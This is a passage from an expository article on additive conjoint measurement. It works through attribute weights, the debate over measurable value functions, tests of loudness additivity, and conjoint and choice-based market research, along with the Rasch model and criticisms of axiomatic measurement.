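$$v(x) = \lambda_1 v_1(x_1) + \dots + \lambda_n v_n(x_n).$$

In the job example, salaries from 40 to 58 thousand span 4 units of value, and commutes from 60 to 20 minutes span 3. The weights are therefore 4/7 for salary and 3/7 for commute. If the salaries on offer run only from 40 to 47 thousand, salary spans 2 units and the weights become 2/5 and 3/5, so commute now has the larger weight although no preference has changed.

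Keeping the old weights would produce a wrong recommendation. The job (47, 60) has the best salary in the new range and the worst commute, so it would score 4/7, while (40, 20) would score 3/7. But the original scores are 2 and 3, so the person prefers (40, 20). With the new weights the jobs score 2/5 and 3/5, which matches the person's preference.

A weight thus measures the value of going from the worst level of an attribute to the best, relative to the same change on the others. Saying that salary is "more important" than commute without specifying the ranges does not determine a weight. Bouyssou and Pirlot say that assessing weights by asking which attribute is more important "makes no sense". An analyst can instead ask for two jobs that are equally good. The job (52, 60) is as good as (40, 20), and a salary of 52 is three quarters of the way up the salary scale. Three quarters of the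 salary weight must therefore equal the whole commute weight, which again gives weights of 4/7 for salary and 3/7 for commute.

### Scoring one attribute at a time

Analysts often construct the scale for each attribute separately and ask about trade-offs only when they set the weights. In *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, Smith and Dyer (2021) describe a disagreement they had about this practice while reviewing the Air Force study. James Smith held that mutual preferential independence was enough to justify an additive model. James Dyer agreed that it guarantees that additive scales exist, but argued that scoring attributes separately also assumes that people have measurable strengths of preference.

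A value function is measurable if differences between its values show how large an improvement is. Suppose a doctor rates San Francisco 100, Boston 60, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0 as places to live. If her scale is measurable, moving from Boston to San Francisco is a bigger improvement for her than moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago. If the ratings only rank the cities by preference, they don't imply this.

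Dyer bases his case on an example in which *q* is the quality of someone's health, from 0.2 to 1, and *l* is the number of years they live, up to 50. Their strength of preference is *q*√*l* times a consumption term, which is fixed here. Preferential independence holds because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If an analyst asks which level of health lies halfway in value between 0.2 and 1, the natural answer is 0.6, because value is proportional to *q* when *l* is fixed.

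For the additive model, however, "halfway" must mean that the person would give up the same number of years for either half of the improvement. That level is about 0.447. Starting with 50 years, the person would give up 40 of them to go either from 0.2 to 0.447 or from 0.447 to 1. If 0.6 is used as the halfway level instead, the person would give up about 44 years for the first half and 32 for the second. An additive model that scores these two halves equally must get at least one of the trades wrong.

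Separate scoring would have worked under the conditions that Dyer and Rakesh Sarin gave in 1979. Besides mutual preferential independence, they require difference consistency, which means that if *x* is preferred to *y*, going from some worse option to *x* is a bigger improvement than going from that same option to *y*. They also require difference independence for one of the attributes, so that a given change in that attribute is an equally large improvement whatever the levels of the others. The health example violates difference independence because better health is worth more to someone who will live longer.

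Smith objected that no choice reveals a strength of preference. The economist Mark Machina wrote that if asked to compare two such strengths, he would "respond to this question by asking what it meant". Smith proposed using money instead. If a job in Los Angeles at $100,000 is exactly as good as one in Ann Arbor at $120,000 with the same prestige, then Los Angeles is worth $20,000 more. Adding such amounts to the salary gives an additive value function based on preferences alone. Dyer replied that this works only if the $20,000 stays the same at every salary, which is difference independence measured in dollars. Someone with a higher salary might well pay more to live in San Francisco. Smith's method also makes value rise linearly with money.

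Smith later began checking difference independence as well as preferential independence. His original claim was still correct within its limits, because the theorem uses only preferences and an analyst who asks only trade-off questions can ignore strength of preference. But these questions are hard. Smith and Dyer know of only one application that used the trade-off version of the halfway question, and they suspect that even there people answered the easier version.

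UTA avoids the problem too, since it relies on rankings of whole options. With other methods, people judge strength of preference directly. MACBETH users, for example, call the difference between two levels weak, strong or extreme. In the deck-of-cards method, people rank options and insert more blank cards where the gap is larger. Grillo and Zappalà (2026), in *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation*, spread this task over short sessions of three to five options each and update an additive value function after every session. They tested it on simulated people in 768 configurations, many with inconsistent answers. Their better algorithm ordered 84.6% of pairs correctly on average and found the best option about half the time. Without the cards' information, these figures were 83.5% and 47%, so the cards helped only a little. They also assumed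 what Smith had questioned, because they generated the number of cards from differences in an additive value function.

### Value and utility

Decision analysts rank gambles by their probability-weighted average utility, using a utility function in place of the value function. The utility function may not be additive even when the value function is.

A fair coin decides each of two gambles on jobs. The first gives either (58, 20), the best job in the grid, or (40, 60), the worst. The second gives either (58, 60) or (40, 20). Both offer the same chances of each salary and of each commute. If utility is the sum of the scores, the first gamble gives 7 or 0 and the second gives 4 or 3, so both average 3.5. But a cautious person's utility might be the square root of the sum. This ranks the jobs in the same order, but the first gamble now averages 1.32 and the second 1.87.

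Utility is additive only if the person is indifferent between all such pairs of gambles, a condition called additive independence. Peter Fishburn studied conditions of this kind in 1965. A weaker one, mutual utility independence, requires that preferences among gambles on some of the attributes do not depend on the fixed levels of the rest. Abdellaoui and Gonzales show that for two attributes it leads to

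$$u(x_1, x_2) = k_1 u_1(x_1) + k_2 u_2(x_2) + k\,k_1 k_2\, u_1(x_1)\,u_2(x_2).$$

If *k* is negative, the attributes are substitutes, so doing well on one makes the other matter less. If *k* is positive, they are complements. If *k* is zero, utility is additive. Given mutual utility independence, indifference between a single pair of gambles like the two above establishes additivity, as long as the levels involved differ in value.

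### Attributes with few levels

Solvability usually fails on attributes that vary in steps, such as the number of rooms in a flat or the broad states of health that doctors distinguish. Gonzales (2013), in *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not*, proves that the theorem still holds if enough of the other attributes are fully solvable. Three are enough with weak order, independence and the Archimedean axiom, and two are enough if they also satisfy the Thomsen condition. In a medical decision, these two could be money and length of life, which vary almost continuously. The analyst first builds scales for them and then values each change in the state of health by the change in money or years that would offset it. Gonzales also constructs rankings that have no additive scales to show that one solvable attribute is not enough, and that two are not enough without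 the Thomsen condition.

Some changes in health may be too large for money or years to offset. Gonzales's *Additive Utility Without Solvability on All Components* considers three attributes, two of which satisfy only restricted solvability. An extra axiom is then needed to ensure that trade-offs match across the levels of the third attribute, and even then the scales may not be unique. In one example, two attributes each score anywhere from 0 to 1 and the third scores 0, 4 or 9. The first two together can never make up for a step on the third. Changing the third attribute's scores to 0, 3 and 100 would leave the ranking unchanged, so we cannot tell from the person's preferences which of the two steps is larger. Any weight above two thirds for the third attribute would also fit those preferences equally well.

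## Noisy answers and market-research conjoint analysis

The axioms of conjoint measurement do not allow for mistakes. If someone prefers (47, 45) to (43, 32) on Monday and reverses the judgement on Tuesday, their answers do not form a weak order, so no additive scales fit them. Most people's answers vary in this way. Anyone who tests the axioms must therefore decide whether a failure was a mistake or a sign that the attributes do not combine additively.

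### Loudness across two ears

Loudness is a convenient test case because an experimenter can set the intensity of a tone separately at each ear. If loudness is additive, each ear's tone contributes a fixed amount, whatever the tone at the other ear. In *Binaural Additivity of Loudness*, Levelt, Riemersma and Bunt (1972) combined six intensities at the left ear with six at the right, giving 36 pairs. Comparing every pair with every other, in both orders, would have taken 1,260 judgements. They cut the number to 450 by assuming that a pair sounds louder if one of its tones is more intense and the other is no weaker.

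Two listeners went through the 450 comparisons 18 times between them, at soft, medium and loud levels. Each pair got a point for every comparison it won, including the assumed ones, and the scores gave a ranking of the 36 pairs. There are 400 ways to pick three levels for each ear, so each ranking allowed up to 400 tests of double cancellation. Of the tests in which the premises held, only 1.4% violated the axiom. With a suitable zero, the additive scales were power functions of sound pressure with exponents from 0.41 to 0.61, close to the 0.54 found when people assign numbers to loudness directly.

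This experiment could hardly have failed, as Gigerenzer and Strube (1983), in *Are There Limits to Binaural Additivity of Loudness?*, showed. The assumption had settled 810 of the 1,260 comparisons in advance, or about 64%. Their own figure of 82.64% uses a total that counts every comparison twice. Even random answers to the rest would have led to an additive table. To see why, number the intensities at each ear from 0 to 5 and take the pair with levels *i* and *j*. By assumption it beats *W* = (*i* + 1)(*j* + 1) − 1 other pairs and loses to *L* = (6 − *i*)(6 − *j*) − 1. It earns two points for each assumed win, one for each order of presentation. If the listener guesses, it earns one point on average against each of the remaining 35 − *W* − *L* pairs. Its expected score is

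$$2W + (35 - W - L) = 35 + W - L = 7(i+j),$$

which is a perfect sum of a left-ear number and a right-ear number.

For their own experiment, Gigerenzer and Strube used a method that Jean-Claude Falmagne had developed in 1976 to deal with noise. Listeners adjust one tone until two pairs sound equally loud, and they repeat each match 20 or 41 times so that the median can stand in for the exact tie in the axiom. With the left-ear tone first in each pair, the test of cancellation runs as follows:

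1. The listener finds *b* such that (*b*, *r*) matches (*a*, *q*).
2. Using the median *b*, the listener finds *c* such that (*c*, *q*) matches (*b*, *p*).
3. The listener finds *d* such that (*d*, *r*) matches (*a*, *p*).

The first two steps replace *q* with *r* and then *p* with *q*. The third replaces *p* with *r* directly, so *c* and *d* should be equal if loudness is additive. A second test checked whether two such replacements give the same result in either order.

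Twelve listeners, including the two experimenters, did both tests at two frequencies and two intensity levels. At least one law failed in 33 of the 48 cases, where chance alone would have produced about five failures at the 5% level. Only one listener passed under all four conditions. The failures were not large, however, so additivity may still be a fair approximation. Averaged over listeners, the settings that should have been equal differed by 0.4 to 1.0 decibels in the first test and 0.7 to 2.0 in the second, and the equipment moved in steps of 1.5 decibels. Individual listeners erred in both directions, so these averages understate how far some of them departed from additivity.

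Gigerenzer and Strube suggested that a much louder tone at one ear suppresses the softer tone at the other. On their model, loudness adds only while the two ears differ by less than about 12 to 20 decibels, and they had chosen intensities that differed by more than this. Hubner and Ellermeier (1993), in *Additivity of loudness across critical bands*, also applied Falmagne's method, to two frequencies heard together. They too found systematic departures from additivity, and attributed them to the lower tone masking the higher one.

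### How easily a small table passes

A table with three levels on each attribute is the smallest that can violate double cancellation without violating independence. If there are no ties and the ranks rise along every row and down every column, the nine cells can be ranked in 42 ways. Only six of these violate double cancellation, so a ranking picked at random would satisfy it 86% of the time.

A ranking is less likely to pass by luck in a larger table, but double cancellation is then no longer enough to guarantee an additive representation, because longer cancellation conditions may fail. Gigerenzer and Strube cite simulations of tables with seven levels on one attribute and five on the other. Of the rankings that satisfied both independence and double cancellation, 68% had no additive representation.

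The rate of chance success matters for statistical tests too. Karabatsos (2005), in *The exchangeable multinomial model as an approach to testing deterministic axioms*, estimates the probability that a person's answers are consistent with an axiom. An exact axiom requires this probability to be 1. Karabatsos sets a threshold, such as 0.95, and calculates a Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit probabilities above the threshold than probabilities below it. Karabatsos rejects the threshold if the factor is under 1/10.

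One of Karabatsos's data sets, which the captions label as simulated, concerns 109 people who tried to recall a list of words on repeated trials, with words and trials as the two attributes. The answers of 88 people were consistent with double cancellation. The test rejected a threshold of 0.95 but not one of 0.75, a result he counts as moderate support for the axiom. But six of the eight possible answer patterns satisfy double cancellation, so about 82 of the 109 people would have passed if all eight patterns were equally likely.

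### From testing axioms to estimating part-worths

Market researchers had the more practical aim of finding out how much a brand name or a lower price adds to a product's appeal. Paul Green and Vithala Rao brought conjoint measurement into marketing in 1971 to work this out from judgements of whole products. A profile describes each product by listing one level for each attribute.

Early studies often asked people to rank the profiles and analysed the rankings with MONANOVA, a program by the statistician Joseph Kruskal. It looks for the order-preserving rescaling of the data that comes closest to a sum of row and column effects, and reports the remaining misfit as a percentage called stress. This approach is still close to Luce and Tukey's, but it gives the best additive scales even when no perfect ones exist.

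A 1978 review by Green and V. Srinivasan marked the break. They preferred the name "conjoint analysis" and defined it as a method for estimating the structure of a consumer's preferences from overall evaluations of profiles. Researchers now took the additive model as a working assumption and concentrated on estimating its part-worths, the numbers for each level of each attribute. Many replaced rankings with ratings, which ordinary regression can handle.

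Suppose a person rates two brands at three prices on a scale from 0 to 10. The ratings are below, with the additive model's fitted values in brackets.

| | Price 10 | Price 20 | Price 30 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Brand A** | 9 (9) | 6 (6.5) | 3 (2.5) | 6 |
| **Brand B** | 7 (7) | 5 (4.5) | 0 (0.5) | 4 |
| **Average** | 8 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 5 |

The part-worth of a level is its average minus the overall average of 5. Brand A gets +1 and brand B gets −1, while the three prices get +3, +0.5 and −3.5. The fitted value is the overall average plus the two part-worths, for example 5 + 1 + 0.5 = 6.5 for brand A at a price of 20.

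The ratings themselves are not additive, since brand A leads by 2 points at the lowest price, 1 at the middle price and 3 at the highest. Four of the six fitted values are off by half a point. But the fitted values put the products in the same order as the ratings, so the order has an additive representation and MONANOVA would report a stress of zero. A stress of zero here is no evidence that the person's preferences are additive, because with only two brands, double cancellation adds no restriction beyond independence, and any ranking of a 3 by 2 table that satisfies independence has additive scales.

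As in other small tables, the order barely constrains the sizes of the steps. Given that brand A and lower prices are better, it requires only that each price rise matter more than the brand. The part-worths fall by 2.5 points at the first price rise and 4 at the second, but swapping these two losses would fit the order equally well. The difference comes entirely from treating the ratings as numbers with equal steps, which conjoint measurement was designed to avoid.

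Commercial studies have more attributes, and the additive assumption saves a great deal of work in them. Six attributes with three levels each make 729 possible products. An additive model has only 13 numbers to estimate, so a person can rate as few as 18 well-chosen profiles. But 18 profiles are too few to separate most interactions from the part-worths, and an interaction will distort the estimates, often without any visible sign.

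### Choices instead of ratings

Shoppers choose one product from several rather than rating each one. In 1983, Jordan Louviere and George Woodworth combined conjoint analysis with the econometric theory of discrete choice, so that researchers could estimate part-worths from choices. In *Conjoint Choice Experiments*, Haaijer and Wedel describe the resulting procedure, in which people choose one profile from each of several small sets. The usual statistical model is the multinomial logit.

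The logit model rests on random utility theory, which Louviere, Street and colleagues trace to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's work of 1927. Each option has a systematic value *V*, usually the sum of its part-worths, plus a random term that varies from one choice to the next. The person chooses the option with the highest total. If the random terms follow a particular bell-like distribution, the probability of choosing option *j* is

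$$P(j) = \frac{e^{V_j}}{\sum_k e^{V_k}}.$$

The person picks the better of two options 73% of the time when their values differ by 1 and 88% of the time when they differ by 2. An inconsistent answer therefore doesn't refute the model, which predicts how often such answers should occur.

This also means that the noise sets the unit of the part-worths. If two people weigh brand and price the same way but one answers more carelessly, all of that person's part-worths will be closer to zero. The two people's part-worths therefore cannot be compared directly, though ratios such as the value of a brand relative to a price cut can be.

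| | Conjoint measurement | Conjoint analysis of ratings | Choice experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Input** | a ranking of combinations, ideally with exact ties | ratings of selected profiles | choices from small sets, often pooled across people |
| **Error** | none allowed | gaps between ratings and fitted values | a random part of utility |
| **Additivity** | tested through the axioms | usually assumed | assumed unless the analyst adds interactions |
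| **Meaning of the numbers** | interval scales with a common unit, derived from order | points on the rating scale | values in units set by the noise |

Many social scientists now avoid assuming additivity. According to *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022), by far the most popular approach among them is one that Jens Hainmueller, Daniel Hopkins and Teppei Yamamoto introduced in 2014. The researcher randomly assigns the levels of every attribute and estimates the average effect of changing one attribute across all the combinations of the others. In the brand example, the gaps of 2, 1 and 3 points average 2. That average is correct even when the gaps are unequal, but it hides the differences between them.

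The 2022 paper starts with a simpler question, whether an attribute matters at all. Its test keeps people's answers fixed, redraws the attribute's levels at random many times, and checks whether the real levels are more closely related to the answers than the redrawn ones. The same method can test some common assumptions, for instance that the order of two profiles does not affect the choice.

In 2010, Louviere, Flynn and Carson objected to calling such studies conjoint analysis. Their main complaint was that many studies described as conjoint analysis are really discrete choice experiments, which they said have a long-tested basis in random utility theory. They argued that traditional conjoint analysis is generally inconsistent with the economic theory of demand and unsuitable for assessing policies or welfare.

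Louviere had earlier been more accommodating. In *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory*, Hensher, Louviere and Swait (1999) set out to place conjoint techniques within the random utility framework. Usage did not change after 2010 either. A 2016 guide to analysing discrete choice experiments, cited in Healthcare Economist's *What is the difference between a conjoint analysis and a discrete choice experiment?*, came from a health research society's "Conjoint Analysis" task force.

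The objection is right that random utility theory has an account of error and Luce and Tukey's theory does not. It is less persuasive if it means that the two theories have nothing in common. If a logit model has no interactions, a ranking of products by how often people would choose each over some fixed alternative depends only on the sum of each product's part-worths, so the ranking must satisfy double cancellation. Luce and Tukey's theory applied this axiom to a person's preferences. Here it applies to choice probabilities, and enough data could refute it.

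### The Rasch model of test scores

Psychologists who study mental tests have had a similar argument. The Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, gives each person an ability *a* and each question an easiness *b*. The probability *p* of a correct answer satisfies

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b.$$

In the Rasch model, people and questions are the two attributes, and the ranking of the response probabilities has an additive representation by construction. Perline, Wright and Wainer argued in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (1979) that the model was the practical version of conjoint measurement that psychology needed, because ordinary statistics can test its fit.

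In their first example, Perline and colleagues used nine yes-or-no facts about 490 released prisoners, such as whether they had a history of drug use, to measure the "ability" to complete parole. Rasch and MONANOVA estimates were almost identical, with correlations of 0.997 for people and 0.985 for the nine facts, but this agreement doesn't show that the model is true. The overall fit looked good, but six of the nine facts had a different easiness for people with low scores than for people with high scores, which violates the model. The researchers concede that the statistical tests were less clear-cut than they had implied.

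Andrew Kyngdon objected in 2008 that the Rasch model relates numbers to probabilities, which are already numbers, whereas conjoint measurement starts from an observed order among things. Michell added a paradox. If people stopped making errors, each person would correctly answer every question up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it, and the data would show only the order of the people and the questions. Making the test more precise would remove the equal intervals, so they must have come from the noise. The same argument applies to part-worths from a logit model. A defender can reply that error rates are observations like any others, and that if they follow a stable law, they carry real information about distances. Whether they follow such a law must be tested, not assumed because the model is convenient.

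Testing the cancellation axioms takes a lot of data. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* simulated test results that violated the model to varying degrees. With 250 people, the check for double cancellation often missed the violations, but with 1,000 it worked quite consistently. *On Bayesian Testing of Additive Conjoint Measurement Axioms Using Synthetic Likelihood* (Karabatsos, 2017) tested the whole hierarchy of cancellation conditions at once.

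### Cliff's charge

In 1973, the psychologist Norman Cliff asked for "one really striking empirical example" in which axiomatic measurement simplified a field or led to a new insight. Perline and colleagues offered the Rasch model in answer. Cliff was evidently not satisfied, because in 1992 he described abstract measurement theory as a revolution that never happened. He said this was partly because the mathematics put psychologists off. Narens and Luce replied in 1993 with a comment on the "nonrevolution" (their quotation marks).

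In *The Ongoing Dialog between Empirical Science and Measurement Theory*, Luce (1996) lists error among the unresolved problems and suspects that solving it may need something quite different from the classical methods. He also writes that scientific applications had reached only "the tip of the iceberg". He still considers additive conjoint structures moderately important in the behavioural sciences. They match the common practice of studying which changes in two variables offset each other, and they helped to start what he calls a "cottage industry" of business applications.

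The business applications are weak evidence for the theory, since market researchers kept the additive model but mostly dropped the tests. Luce's remaining example, cumulative prospect theory, is stronger evidence. It is a leading account of how people choose among gambles and rests partly on conjoint measurement, and experimenters have tested predictions derived from the axioms.
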